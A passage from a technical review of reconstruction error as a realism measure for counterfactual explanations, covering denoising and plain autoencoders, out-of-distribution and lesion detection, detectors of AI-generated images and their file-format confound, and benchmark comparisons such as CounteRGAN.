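A network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had an area of low error away from the real digits' codes. An image decoded from this area has some features of the training digits but does not look like any digit. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a real digit was 1.61. The units are unclear (an average over pixels between 0 and 1 could not reach 8.47), so the ratios are more informative than the values.

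Those ratios probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use. A two-number code cannot capture the details of handwriting, so every real digit reconstructs poorly, and a wider code would lower those errors considerably. The constructed images came out of the decoder, so two numbers describe them completely, and an image's error is exactly zero if the encoder returns the code that produced it. An image from elsewhere would rarely fit so well. A search that lowers the autoencoder's error directly could still arrive at one of the constructed images.

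Some low-error regions with few data points were harmless. One, at the edge of the area for 1s, corresponded to a 1 drawn diagonally, which is uncommon but realistic.

Whether the failures were easy to find depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed that set the network's starting weights. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Two researchers who train the same design on the same data could therefore give the same counterfactual very different scores. Testing the two networks on held-out real digits would not reveal which one had the problem.

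Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such failures before relying on a network. A grid search works when the code has only two numbers. For larger codes, they suggest starting from decoded images and using gradient descent to look for unrealistic inputs with low reconstruction error. The search needs no labelled examples, but someone has to look at what it finds. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a search through a large code space can easily miss a small region where the network fails.

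### What denoising changes

Bouman and Heskes did not test denoising autoencoders, but the linear case is easy to work out. The following figures are an original calculation. Let the data form a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 along a main axis and almost none across it, and let an ideal network train with $\sigma = 0.1$. In a direction where the data have variance $v$, the network multiplies the input's distance from the centre by

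$$\frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

The network multiplies an input's coordinate across the axis by almost 0 and its coordinate along the axis by 1/1.01. A point 10 standard deviations out along the axis moves inwards by 0.099, which gives a direct squared error of 0.0098. PCA would give the same point an error of zero. Denoising makes the network pull every input slightly towards the data, so the error grows with the square of the distance along the axis.

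However, the error grows very slowly along the axis. A point at the centre of the cloud, moved 0.1 off the axis, has an error of about 0.01, the same as the point 10 standard deviations out. A displacement along the axis therefore produces the same error as a displacement across it that is one hundredth as long.

In this example, the distant point's error of 0.0098 would stand out because real points average 0.0001. But real data usually also vary slightly in many minor directions. Each direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the average error of real points, so four of them raise it to 0.0101. A point 10 standard deviations out along the main axis, and exactly average in every other direction, would then have a lower error than the average real point.

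More noise helps here. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the same distant point moves inwards by 2 and has an error of 4, while real points have an average error of about 0.08. As before, though, heavy noise can merge separate clusters.

This calculation assumes that the network follows the same rule far from the data as it does near it. In practice, small noise never produces a training example 10 standard deviations out. In a version of Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment with too little noise, the arrows $r(x) - x$ still behaved well near the spiral but were "out of control" farther out, because too few noisy examples had landed there.

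The faulty network had an attractor away from the spiral, a point that the surrounding arrows led to. Alain and Bengio call this a spurious maximum because the arrows look like those expected around a peak in the density. At the attractor, $r(x) = x$, so the direct error is zero.

The corrupt-and-restore error can detect an unrealistic input between two clusters, but it is much less useful when the unrealistic input is at an attractor. The network moves the noisy copy back toward the input, as it would for a real one, so both versions of the measure can be low.

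Alain and Bengio also attribute spurious maxima to networks with too little capacity and to training that settles on a poor solution. In their experiments, training with enough examples at larger noise levels typically removed the problem. However, they illustrate this in two dimensions, where noise can fill the space around the data far more easily than in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

Bouman and Heskes comment on one method they consider similar to denoising. It perturbs real inputs and trains the network so that the code changes as little as possible. They doubt that this makes an autoencoder reliable, because a constructed anomaly can have a code close to those of real data. They base this judgement on their experiments with plain autoencoders and did not test the method itself.

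### The dispute over the identity shortcut

Researchers disagree about why autoencoders reconstruct unrealistic inputs well. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input.

The evidence comes from MVTec-AD, a collection of images of 15 kinds of industrial product, some with defects. Networks trained on normal items of all 15 kinds reconstructed features from a pretrained image model rather than pixels, and their reconstruction error was used to find defects. As training continued, the error on normal items kept falling, but defect detection peaked and then dropped severely. When each kind of product had its own network, detection kept improving as the error fell.

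You et al. argue that it is easier for a network to copy its input than to learn 15 distributions at once. A single layer that computes $y = xw + b$ can reach zero error by making $w$ the identity matrix and $b$ zero. It will then reconstruct defects perfectly too. This is relevant to realism scores for counterfactuals because Nemirovsky et al. used one network for all ten digits.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reject this explanation for networks with a narrow bottleneck. Suppose the encoder's last layer reduces $D$ numbers to a code of $d$ numbers, and the decoder's first layer expands the code back to $D$. To copy every input, these layers' weight matrices would have to multiply to the $D \times D$ identity. This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, and Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution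 exists if $d < D/2$.

The conclusion is correct, although counting equations and unknowns is not a reliable way to prove it. A standard fact about matrix rank gives a stronger result. The product of the two matrices has rank at most $d$, while the identity has rank $D$, so the autoencoder cannot copy every possible input exactly whenever $d$ is less than $D$.

A narrow code can stop a network from copying every input, but the network may still reconstruct some unrealistic inputs well. For example, PCA with a one-number code cannot copy the whole plane, yet it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for MNIST partly to rule out copying as an explanation, and their network still reconstructed unrealistic inputs well. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST that could reconstruct plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments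 of digits, but not a picture of a shirt, so it clearly was not copying everything. Cai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that networks with narrow codes reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to generalisation.

The two explanations partly concern different networks. You and colleagues analyze a one-layer network without a bottleneck, while the proof by Cai and colleagues requires a bottleneck, so both explanations can be right for the networks they cover.

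Cai and colleagues propose that the code should hold exactly as much information as the normal data contain. They tested this by varying the code size of a plain autoencoder on chest X-rays and brain scans. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Code size | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
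|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A narrow code clearly helps on the X-rays, but the size that works best there lowers the AUROC on the Brain Tumor scans by 0.16. Cai and colleagues found the best sizes from results on labelled test images, a practice they call undesirable. Someone scoring counterfactuals usually has no labelled collection of unrealistic inputs to choose the size with.

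### Repairs

You et al. changed their network in three ways to discourage it from copying its input. They fed learned vectors into every layer of the decoder, so that the output depended partly on patterns from training. They prevented each part of the image from using itself or its neighbours in its own reconstruction. They also added Gaussian noise to the features, an idea they took from denoising autoencoders. Their AUROC on MVTec-AD was 0.965, against 0.881 for the best competing method, but that score reflects all three changes together.

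Later work found weaknesses in these changes. *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) criticises the learned vectors for being the same for every class of object. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that adding noise to features has limited effect on complex medical and industrial datasets, and proposes a low-rank noisy bottleneck instead. This suggests that noise alone may not be enough on varied data, but it is only indirect evidence about denoising autoencoders, because the noise is added inside the network rather than to the input. The finding also comes from a paper that promotes a competing method.

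Another approach is to limit what the decoder can receive. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory holds a fixed number of codes learned in training, such as 100 for MNIST. The network compares each input's code with the stored codes and gives more weight to the more similar ones. It then sets very small weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and sends the decoder the weighted average of the stored codes instead of the input's own code.

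When given a 9, a network trained in this way only on 5s outputs a 5 of roughly similar shape, so the error is large. The plain autoencoder reconstructs the 9 fairly well.

The memory also prevents the kind of failure seen at (100, 100), because a weighted average of stored codes cannot lie beyond all of them. It doesn't prevent failures between clusters, because an average of the stored codes for a 0 and a 1 may decode to a blend of the two digits. Gong and colleagues remove the small weights because a mixture of many codes could reconstruct an anomaly.

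The average gains over a plain autoencoder were modest. AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a set of pedestrian surveillance videos. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it rose from 0.571 to 0.609, which is still close to chance. The module added less than a millisecond per video frame.

The more serious drawback is that a limited memory may not represent unusual real inputs well. Bouman and Heskes say such a memory severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct, but give no figures. Cai and colleagues compared a memory network with a plain autoencoder of the same code size. The memory helped slightly on both X-ray datasets but lowered the AUROC on BraTS2021 from 0.826 to 0.639, with large differences between runs. Brain scans vary more between healthy people than chest X-rays do, which may explain the drop.

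An easier repair leaves the network unchanged and also checks whether the input's code is unusual. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* applies this check to plain autoencoders, each trained on a single MNIST digit. In the one trained on 0s, some images of other digits had lower errors than at least 48% of the real 0s in the test set, so no error threshold could reject those images without also rejecting about half of the real 0s.

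The added check is the Mahalanobis distance of the code $z$ from the average training code $\mu$:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. The distance measures how many standard deviations a code is from the average, accounting for correlations between the numbers in the code. The final score is the sum of this distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out real data.

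In the diagonal example, if the data are spread evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the code of (100, 100) is about 345 standard deviations from the average code. The point's reconstruction error is still zero, but its combined score would be very large.

On MNIST, the combined score gave a higher AUROC than the error alone for eight of the ten digits. For 3s it rose from 0.861 to 0.912, and for 8s from 0.778 to 0.836, but for 5s it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. Adding the distance also lowered the AUROC when the code was very wide, from 0.848 to 0.773 for 0s with a 512-number code. The distance is easy to add, but it can make the score worse, and a user without labelled unrealistic inputs would not know.

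When one network covers several classes, the average code can fall in the empty space between them, so an unrealistic blend of two classes might be closer to the average than any real input. The paper left both multiple classes and denoising autoencoders to future work. Based on their own experiments, Bouman and Heskes add that distances in the code space don't always work.

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues targets the cause most directly, by raising the error on samples from its own density during training. That density must have a finite total, so the error cannot be zero along an endless line, as it is in PCA. If the network reconstructs an unrealistic input well, training should eventually sample that input and raise its error.

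This works only if the sampler finds the input. Yoon and colleagues describe how the usual shortcuts fail. A sampler that starts at the training data and takes only a few steps never reaches a distant region of low error, so the error there stays low after training. Denoising at low noise has a similar problem, because its training examples also stay close to the data. Continuing the same chains of samples across training steps lets them travel farther, but in their experiments the chains became correlated and missed parts of the distribution. Restarting some chains from random noise gave better samples, but the density was still inaccurate.

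Their solution is to search the images that the decoder can produce for ones with low error, then start the sampler from those. On a test distribution with eight clusters in the plane, this recovered the density well. The method searches the same set of images in which Bouman and Heskes found their false digits, so in principle training would raise the errors of those images. Bouman and Heskes say that the method does constrain reconstruction outside the data, but they did not try it on their own examples.

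## Tests on labelled data: foreign datasets, anomalies and synthetic images

A deliberate search can find unrealistic images that reconstruct almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how often the measure fails on inputs that nobody built to fool it. To find out, researchers train a network on one dataset, mix that dataset's held-out test images with images from another source, and compute the AUROC to see how well reconstruction error separates the two groups. An AUROC below 0.5 means the foreign images usually reconstruct better than the test images, so the measure would rate them as more realistic.

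### Foreign datasets

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, ran fifteen comparisons of this kind on four datasets of small images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (mostly animals and vehicles), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The foreign images came from a different dataset in seven comparisons and were flipped copies of images from the same dataset in the other eight.

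One of the methods was a plain autoencoder with the direct error. None was an ordinary denoising autoencoder, but a diffusion model at a single noise level is similar. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise of many strengths, and it generates images by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. Graham and colleagues added noise to each test image up to step 250 of 1,000, used the model to remove it, and measured the squared distance between the result and the original. This is the corrupt-and-restore error, except that the model removes the noise in several steps instead of one.

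| Trained on | Foreign images | Plain autoencoder | Diffusion model, one noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 |

The plain autoencoder ranks images almost perfectly in some comparisons and almost entirely backwards in others. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave a random image of a house number a lower error than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 97% of the time. Its AUROC averages 0.54 over all fifteen comparisons, barely better than chance. The single-level diffusion model averages 0.67, but it also ranks house numbers as more realistic than CIFAR-10 photographs.

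Changing the size of the code helped on some pairs of datasets and hurt on others. Adding a fourth layer, which makes the code smaller, raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.750 to 0.951. It lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.753 to 0.664, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed close to zero. Graham and colleagues found no setting of any single-bottleneck method that worked well on every pair.

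Bouman and Heskes did not test variational autoencoders, but they mention that Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) observed a similar failure in them, with some out-of-distribution inputs going completely undetected.

### Simple images reconstruct well

Most of these failures happen because simple images have little detail to get wrong, so they get low errors whatever the network was trained on. House numbers tend to be smooth strokes on plain backgrounds, so even a network trained only on animals and vehicles reconstructs them well. Graham and colleagues noticed that their autoencoder-based methods did well when the foreign images had more complicated textures than the training images, and badly when the textures were simpler.

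Swapping the training dataset and the foreign dataset shows how strong this effect is. If the error depended only on the image and not on the training data, the swap would turn an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, and the two values would sum to 1. If the error tracked fit to the training data perfectly, both values would be 1 and the sum would be 2. For the plain autoencoder, the sum is 1.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 1.03 for CelebA and SVHN, and 1.17 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so the training data hardly affected the ranking. The single-level diffusion model does better, with sums of 1.28, 1.62 and 1.40 for the same pairs, which suggests that denoising reduces the problem without removing it.

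The same effect can occur within one dataset. Fading an ordinary image $x$ halfway towards the average image $\mu$ gives $x' = \mu + (x - \mu)/2$. In PCA, and in an ideal denoising autoencoder for Gaussian data, halving $x - \mu$ also halves the difference between input and reconstruction. The faded image therefore has a quarter of the original's squared error, although fading does not make it more realistic.

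Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, measured how reconstruction error varies with image complexity in real photographs, using autoencoders from image generators such as the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They cut the photographs into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and estimated each patch's complexity by its file size after JPEG compression. More complex patches tended to have higher error. Since all the patches came from real photographs, differences in realism can't explain the trend.

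The benchmark's flipped images have the same pixel values and detail as the originals, and so the same complexity. Any difference in error must therefore come from what the network has learned. The plain autoencoder's AUROC on the eight flipped comparisons was between 0.499 and 0.590. For some of these, an AUROC near chance (0.5) is correct, since a mirrored face is still an ordinary face. But an upside-down face is plainly unlike anything in CelebA, and the plain autoencoder's AUROC on that comparison was only 0.532, against 0.781 for the single-level diffusion model.

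Bouman and Heskes list two possible explanations for this from other researchers. Havtorn and colleagues suggest that real and foreign images share low-level features, such as edges and smooth patches, so a network that learns to reconstruct them in one dataset can reconstruct them in another. Zhou proposes that foreign data can produce smaller activations in the network than the training data, as a dark or flat image might well do. Neither explanation has the direct experimental support that the flipped images give to the role of complexity.

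One remedy is to correct the score for complexity. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) does this for a diffusion model's estimate of the log density, which complexity also affects strongly. The estimate is a sum of terms from different noise levels, and the corrected score is the part from low noise levels divided by the total. The paper reports results comparable to the best methods that use generative models. Published realism scores for counterfactuals normally have no such correction, so a method could improve its score by slightly blurring its images.

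### Brain scans and the choice of noise

Medical researchers use reconstruction error to find lesions. They train a network on healthy tissue and look for the parts of a patient's scan that it reconstructs badly. The complexity of the whole image matters less because every image shows the same organ. *Semi-supervised Learning using Denoising Autoencoders for Brain Lesion Detection and Segmentation* (2016) describes an early version, which used a single-layer denoising autoencoder trained on small patches of brain scans that contained no lesions.

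In *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Kascenas, Pugeault and O’Neil (2022) used a denoising autoencoder because it does not need a narrow code. A narrow code tends to make an autoencoder reconstruct even the healthy parts of a scan badly, and that error can hide the error from a lesion. Without a narrow code, the type of noise determines which anomalies the autoencoder removes.

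Independent noise in each pixel is poor preparation for removing a large lesion. Consider an original example in which a healthy patch of 400 pixels has uniform brightness, which varies from patch to patch with a standard deviation of 0.05. A lesion raises the brightness of one patch by 0.2. Suppose the network trained with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each pixel. Averaged over 400 pixels, that noise has a variance of only $0.2^2/400 = 0.0001$. The ideal network therefore keeps a fraction

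$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.0001} \approx 0.96$$

of the extra brightness, and reconstructs the lesion almost perfectly. Now suppose that the training noise is coarse, so that all 400 pixels in a patch receive the same random shift, again with standard deviation 0.2. The noise variance of the patch is then 0.04, and the fraction falls to 0.06. The network treats the lesion as noise and removes nearly all of it, which makes the squared error about 600 times larger.

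This fits the results on brain scans. The same group later tested denoising autoencoders on tumours in MRI and on haemorrhages, ischaemia and tumours in CT, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy from training with coarse noise. Denoising autoencoders have outlined tumours in MRI better than plain and variational autoencoders, which perform about as well as each other. On multiple sclerosis lesions, however, denoising autoencoders have done worse than both. These lesions are often much smaller than tumours, so noise that suits tumours may be too coarse for them.

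Wyatt et al. (2022), in *AnoDDPM*, met the same problem in diffusion models. They report that a model using Gaussian noise fails to capture larger anomalies, so they replaced it with simplex noise, which has smooth patterns at several scales. In a small test on 22 MRI scans with tumours, their method outperformed both Gaussian diffusion and an older method, with a gain of 25.5% in the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the detected area and the real one. The best noise depends on the task, however. When Graham and colleagues adapted the method to detect whole foreign images, they found that simplex noise made it worse and went back to Gaussian noise.

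Someone who scores counterfactuals must make the same choice without knowing what the errors will look like. A network trained with fine noise can miss a counterfactual that brightens or darkens a large area, even if it reliably penalises stray pixels.

### Many noise levels instead of one

Adding more noise has much the same effect as narrowing the code, and the noise level in a diffusion model can be changed without retraining. With a model trained on SVHN, reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the originals after about 500 to 600 of the 1,000 noising steps, while reconstructions of images from other datasets began to look different after only 100. Beyond about 700 steps, the output was more like a newly generated image than a reconstruction.

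Graham and colleagues therefore reconstructed each image from 100 different noise levels. They compared each reconstruction with the original using both squared error and LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations that two images produce in an image classifier. LPIPS agrees with human judgements of similarity better than squared error does. They then expressed each of the 200 measurements in standard deviations from its average on held-out real images and took the mean. Without this scaling, the heavy noise levels would dominate the mean because their errors are much larger.

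The full method had the highest average rank of the nine compared, but it combines two changes. Tests of its parts show how much each change adds. The averages in the last column were calculated for this report from the published results.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Average of 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, squared error | 0.378 | 0.602 | 0.918 | 0.668 |
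| 100 levels, squared error | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.924 | 0.717 |
| 100 levels, LPIPS | 0.985 | 0.505 | 0.954 | 0.748 |
| 100 levels, both | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.974 | 0.795 |

With squared error alone, increasing the number of noise levels from one to 100 raises the average score by about 0.05. Adding LPIPS raises it by another 0.08. On the notoriously hard pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the extra levels barely help, and the score stays worse than chance until LPIPS is added. LPIPS uses a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, so part of the improvement comes from knowledge that a network trained only on the real data would not have. LPIPS also has failures of its own, and when used alone on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it does no better than chance.

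The extra noise levels help more on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where using both distances but only the lightest fifth of the noise range lowers the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.697. On SVHN against its own upside-down images, dropping the heaviest 60% of the range instead raises the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.636. These results agree with the theory that no single noise level ranks all inputs correctly. A wide range of levels is a reasonable default for someone who does not know how the unrealistic inputs will differ from the real ones.

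The 100 reconstructions take 5,050 passes through the network per image, whereas the direct error takes one. Using 25 reconstructions instead reduced this to 1,225 passes and lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01 on average.

Graham and colleagues also used six kinds of medical image, such as hand X-rays and abdominal CT scans, training on one kind and treating the others as foreign. At 64 by 64 pixels, the plain autoencoder had AUROCs from 0.895 to 0.994. The single-level diffusion model was no better overall, at 0.877 to 0.990, but the full method scored at least 0.993 on every kind. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies the approach to brain and abdominal scans, with a separate model for each.

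### Foreign datasets and near misses

A hand X-ray and an abdominal CT scan are easy to tell apart. Counterfactuals are harder to tell apart from real inputs, because a counterfactual is usually a real input with only a small part changed.

Some benchmarks hold out some classes of one dataset, such as some of the MNIST digits, and treat them as anomalies. Bouman and Heskes explain that this design is common because image datasets with true anomalies are extremely rare, and that there is no agreement on which digits, or how many, should count as normal. A held-out 9 is closer to the training data than a picture of a shirt would be, but it is still a well-formed digit. Because the design includes no malformed digits, it only tests whether the error separates two groups of real images.

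Foreign data that resemble the training data may also require different noise levels. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) compares one set of satellite images with another. A diffusion model fixes the overall structure of an image at high noise and fills in the details at low noise. All satellite images have a similar overall structure, so the paper measures the error at low noise. One of its scores is the corrupt-and-restore error, averaged over several random noise samples.

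A rough calculation shows why near misses are difficult to detect. Suppose the errors of real images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If foreign images score 5 higher on average, with the same spread, the AUROC is above 0.999. If instead an unrealistic edit adds only 0.2 to the error of the image it starts from, the AUROC for edited against unedited images is 0.56, because the edit changes the error much less than the errors of real images vary.

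Comparing each counterfactual with its original image avoids this problem by cancelling the variation between images. In this example, it would reveal the edit every time. Averaging over many counterfactuals, as Nemirovsky and colleagues did, also helps. With 10,000 images, the random error in the average is only 0.01, so a shift of 0.2 is obvious. But a slight blur could shift the average by a similar amount in the other direction, and the average doesn't show which of the two caused the change.

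### Low error as a sign of a synthetic image

Researchers who try to detect AI-generated images interpret reconstruction error the opposite way, treating an unusually low value as evidence that an image is synthetic.

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) bases its detector on the idea that a diffusion model reconstructs images from diffusion models more accurately than it reconstructs photographs. The method converts an image into noise by running the generation process backwards, then runs it forwards to get a reconstruction. Both directions are deterministic. The absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction at every pixel forms an error image, and a separate classifier learns from these error images to tell real images from generated ones.

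Their explanation is that a generated image and its reconstruction both come from the distribution the model has learned, so the two are close. A photograph comes from a slightly different distribution, so reconstruction changes it more by moving it into the model's distribution. *LaRE²* (2024) reports a visible gap after even a single denoising step, with higher errors for real images than for generated ones in a sample of 1,000.

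Ricker and colleagues found that detecting images from many generators does not require the diffusion process. Stable Diffusion and similar models generate a code, then use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into an image. Like the false digits of Bouman and Heskes, these images reconstruct well because they are decoder outputs, and the matching encoder can approximately recover the codes that produced them. A photograph is usually not the decoder's output for any code, so the autoencoder can only reconstruct something close to it.

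This method, AEROBLADE, was tested on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven versions of Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and Midjourney. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is variational, and Kandinsky's is a variant with a discrete code. The table gives average precision, which measures how well the method ranks generated images ahead of real ones. With equal numbers of each, a random ranking would score about 0.5. The first four rows use LPIPS with activations from one layer of the classifier.

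| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.992 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.716 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.997 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.858 |
| Lowest error of the three | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Lowest, with squared error | 0.534 | 0.792 | 0.882 | 0.866 |

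An autoencoder detects images from its own generator almost perfectly but can be close to useless on images from others. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but Ricker and colleagues infer from these results that it resembles Stable Diffusion 2's. Squared error, which realism scores normally use, does much worse than LPIPS and is near chance on Stable Diffusion 1.1. Adding more than one or two diffusion steps to the reconstruction made detection worse.

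### File formats and other confounds

While testing DIRE on the same images, Ricker and colleagues found that its published classifier labelled almost everything as generated. They traced the problem to file formats. The published error images for photographs were JPEG files, which discard some detail, while those for generated images were lossless PNG files. In the original test, five combinations of classifier and test data had accuracies of at least 0.996. When they converted the generated images' error files to JPEG as well, every accuracy fell to about 0.50, and the classifiers labelled almost everything as real.

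A second experiment used no photographs. Ricker and colleagues took 1,000 error images from generated pictures and labelled half of them "real". With all files in PNG, accuracy was about 0.5, the level expected by chance. After they converted the half labelled "real" to JPEG, accuracy rose to 0.997–0.999. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had learned to recognise JPEG compression. Generated images may still have lower reconstruction errors, and AEROBLADE's own results support this for matching autoencoders.

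Detectors other than DIRE share the bias. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found it in detectors trained directly on images from GenImage, a large benchmark of real and generated pictures. Compressing a generated image made a detector much more likely to call it natural. To check that compression had not just erased traces of the generator, the paper also compressed photographs of faces that had never been compressed before, and the detector classified them more accurately as the compression increased. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) warns that the difference in formats can significantly alter the results of any detector trained and tested on such data.

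*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) controls for image format. It used DIRE's mixture of formats in its main experiments, then retrained its detector on PNG files only, so the retrained detector could not have learned to tell real images from generated ones by format. Its accuracy remained high on PNG images and on JPEG copies of the same images at two quality levels.

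*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests a version of AEROBLADE on 800 photographs and 700 images from seven generators. Giving all the images the same JPEG compression changed the overall AUROC by only 0.009, so file format does not explain the method's success. The classifier used inside LPIPS and the choice between resizing and cropping mattered much more. Using a different classifier raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. Resizing worked better than cropping at original size for images from BigGAN, an older generator (0.911 against 0.528), but cropping worked better for Midjourney (0.989 against 0.834).

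Zhou and Wang's results also make it less clear why generated images reconstruct well. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 should be the easiest to detect, because the scoring autoencoder belongs to the same family as the one that made them. Their AUROC was 0.807 with the better version of LPIPS, below the 0.983 for GLIDE, which does not use that autoencoder. Zhou and Wang conclude that the data only partially support the expected advantage. Simplicity may be part of the reason, since almost any autoencoder would reconstruct images smoother than a camera's with low error, but they did not test this. With only 100 images per generator, small differences between generators could be due to chance.

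*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes two limits of reconstruction-based detectors. Running a diffusion model on every image is slow, and the results depend on which model reconstructs the image, so a detector may fail on images from an unknown generator.

A synthetic image can be realistic. A convincing generated portrait, for example, may fit the distribution of real portraits well, in which case a low error is correct as a realism score and also useful to a detector. The score is unreliable when the error is low because of how the image was made, whether or not its content is realistic. Many counterfactual methods generate their outputs with a decoder, and if the same autoencoder then scores those outputs, they will tend to get low errors even when they are unrealistic. Training a separate autoencoder for scoring reduces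 this risk, although the Midjourney results suggest that a different autoencoder can also give low errors if it is similar enough to the one used for generation.

The same can happen when a generator changes only part of a real image. Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill in a rectangle in several photographs, then mapped the reconstruction error across each image. The error was clearly lower inside the rectangle than in the rest of the photograph, especially where the content was complex. If a counterfactual method edited photographs this way, a score from that autoencoder could rate the edited image as more realistic than the original.

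## Published comparisons of counterfactual methods

Researchers who propose a new counterfactual method usually compare it with older ones and report an average realism score for each. The comparison by Nemirovsky and colleagues is the main one that uses a denoising autoencoder. Most others use plain autoencoders, often one per class. With both kinds of autoencoder, researchers have found unrealistic counterfactuals with good scores.

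### The CounteRGAN experiments

Nemirovsky and colleagues compared four methods, two of which run a separate search for each input. Regularised gradient descent, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the input in small steps until the classifier gives the desired label, while penalising the total change. The prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise also pulls the input towards a prototype, the average encoding of nearby training examples from the new class.

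The other two are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which makes data, against a discriminator, which learns to tell that data from real data. The standard GAN in this comparison outputs a complete counterfactual. CounteRGAN, the new method, outputs only a change and adds it to the input.

Every method except the standard GAN had a white-box version, which could use the classifier's gradients, and a black-box version, which could use only its outputs. On MNIST, the task was to turn each of the 10,000 test images into a 4. On the diabetes data, which had 154 test patients, Nemirovsky and colleagues cancelled any changes to age, number of pregnancies and a family history score. On COMPAS, the methods could change all 29 features.

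The table shows the average reconstruction errors. The percentages, calculated for this report, place each error on a scale from real data (0%) to random noise (100%).

| Method | MNIST | Diabetes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Held-out real data* | 3.89 | 1.844 | 0.87 |
| Gradient descent, white-box | 4.56 (8%) | 2.20 (59%) | 1.60 (16%) |
| Prototype-guided, white-box | 4.58 (9%) | 2.03 (31%) | 0.78 (−2%) |
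| Standard GAN, white-box | 4.50 (8%) | 3.33 (248%) | 0.57 (−7%) |
| CounteRGAN, white-box | 3.95 (1%) | 1.79 (−9%) | 0.85 (0%) |
| Gradient descent, black-box | 3.94 (1%) | 2.22 (63%) | 1.60 (16%) |
| Prototype-guided, black-box | 3.58 (−4%) | 1.98 (23%) | 0.77 (−2%) |
| CounteRGAN, black-box | 4.37 (6%) | 2.13 (48%) | 0.93 (1%) |
| *Random noise* | 11.99 | 2.443 | 5.43 |

On MNIST, every score is in the lowest tenth of the range. Nemirovsky and colleagues call the results of gradient descent "highly unrealistic" and compare its subtle changes to those of an adversarial attack, yet the white-box version's score of 4.56 is only 8% of the way to noise. The standard GAN scored about the same, although it produced the same image for every input. The score averages errors on single images, so it doesn't measure whether a method's outputs vary.

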